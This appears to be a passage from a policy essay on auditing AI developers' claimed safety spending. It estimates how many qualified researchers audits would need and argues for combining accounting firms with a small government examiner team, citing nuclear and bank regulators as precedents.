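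Rules for evaluating model risk don't transfer easily to auditing spending. Under Anthropic's proposal for independent evaluation, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and could expect reasonable answers to relevant questions. They could publish their criticisms, but not confidential details such as a model's architecture, size or cost. That works well for disputing a claim about biological weapons, but an auditor of spending would need to see what a training run cost, and might have to publish at least the total that included it.

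### How many auditors the work would need

The United States has more than 600,000 licensed accountants, but there is a shortage of independent researchers who can tell what an experiment was for.

Suppose an annual audit covers 60 claimed projects and 20 that the developer didn't claim, and two researchers each spend two days on every project. That comes to 320 days of work, or about one and a half full-time researchers. Auditing five developers would take about seven. If a monthly check took a quarter as much work as an annual one, monthly reports would raise the number of researchers to about 22.

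Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, including those at the AI companies. If half were unavailable because of conflicts of interest, and a tenth of the rest wanted to be auditors, the pool would be about 30 people. This is a very rough guess, and the field has probably grown since. With a pool of that size, annual audits seem feasible, but monthly ones would probably use most of the available people. Work on the White House accord, the Illinois law and AB 1 would draw on many of the same researchers.

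Lawmakers could reduce the demand by having auditors check the chip-hours every month but classify projects only once a year.

### The case for a government examiner

With so few companies and so few qualified people, a state might do better to employ the auditors itself. American regulators already do this where the risks are high. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally limits each to seven years there, and recovers most of its costs from the industry. Bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. A senior examiner who leaves the government must wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

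A government examiner doesn't need to win or keep a client. One team could see all five developers' projects, which would help it classify them consistently, and could use legal powers that a private firm lacks. The cost would be small. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an official estimate of $5m to $10m a year for administering an earlier version of the auditor scheme. At $500,000 each, the same money would pay for 10 to 20 researchers.

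Governments rarely pay that much, but they can attract good people with interesting work and access to the best models, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done in recruiting more than 100 technical staff. A bigger worry is that government examiners differ in how strict they are. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners inspected in turn on a fixed schedule. The federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. The state examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the study found no sign that hopes of a job at the banks made them lenient. A Californian examiner might likewise hesitate to find that one of the state's largest employers had broken the law.

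An examiner who answers to politicians could also be too strict with a company those politicians dislike. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each ruling, and allowing appeals, would help with both problems.

Dividing the audit between accounting firms and a small government team seems better than giving all of it to either. The state would appoint the firms and pay them from a common fund, and they could test the costs, chip-hours and completeness of the accounts. The government team could decide which projects count as safety, because that judgement is worth the most to a developer and is the hardest for anyone else to check.
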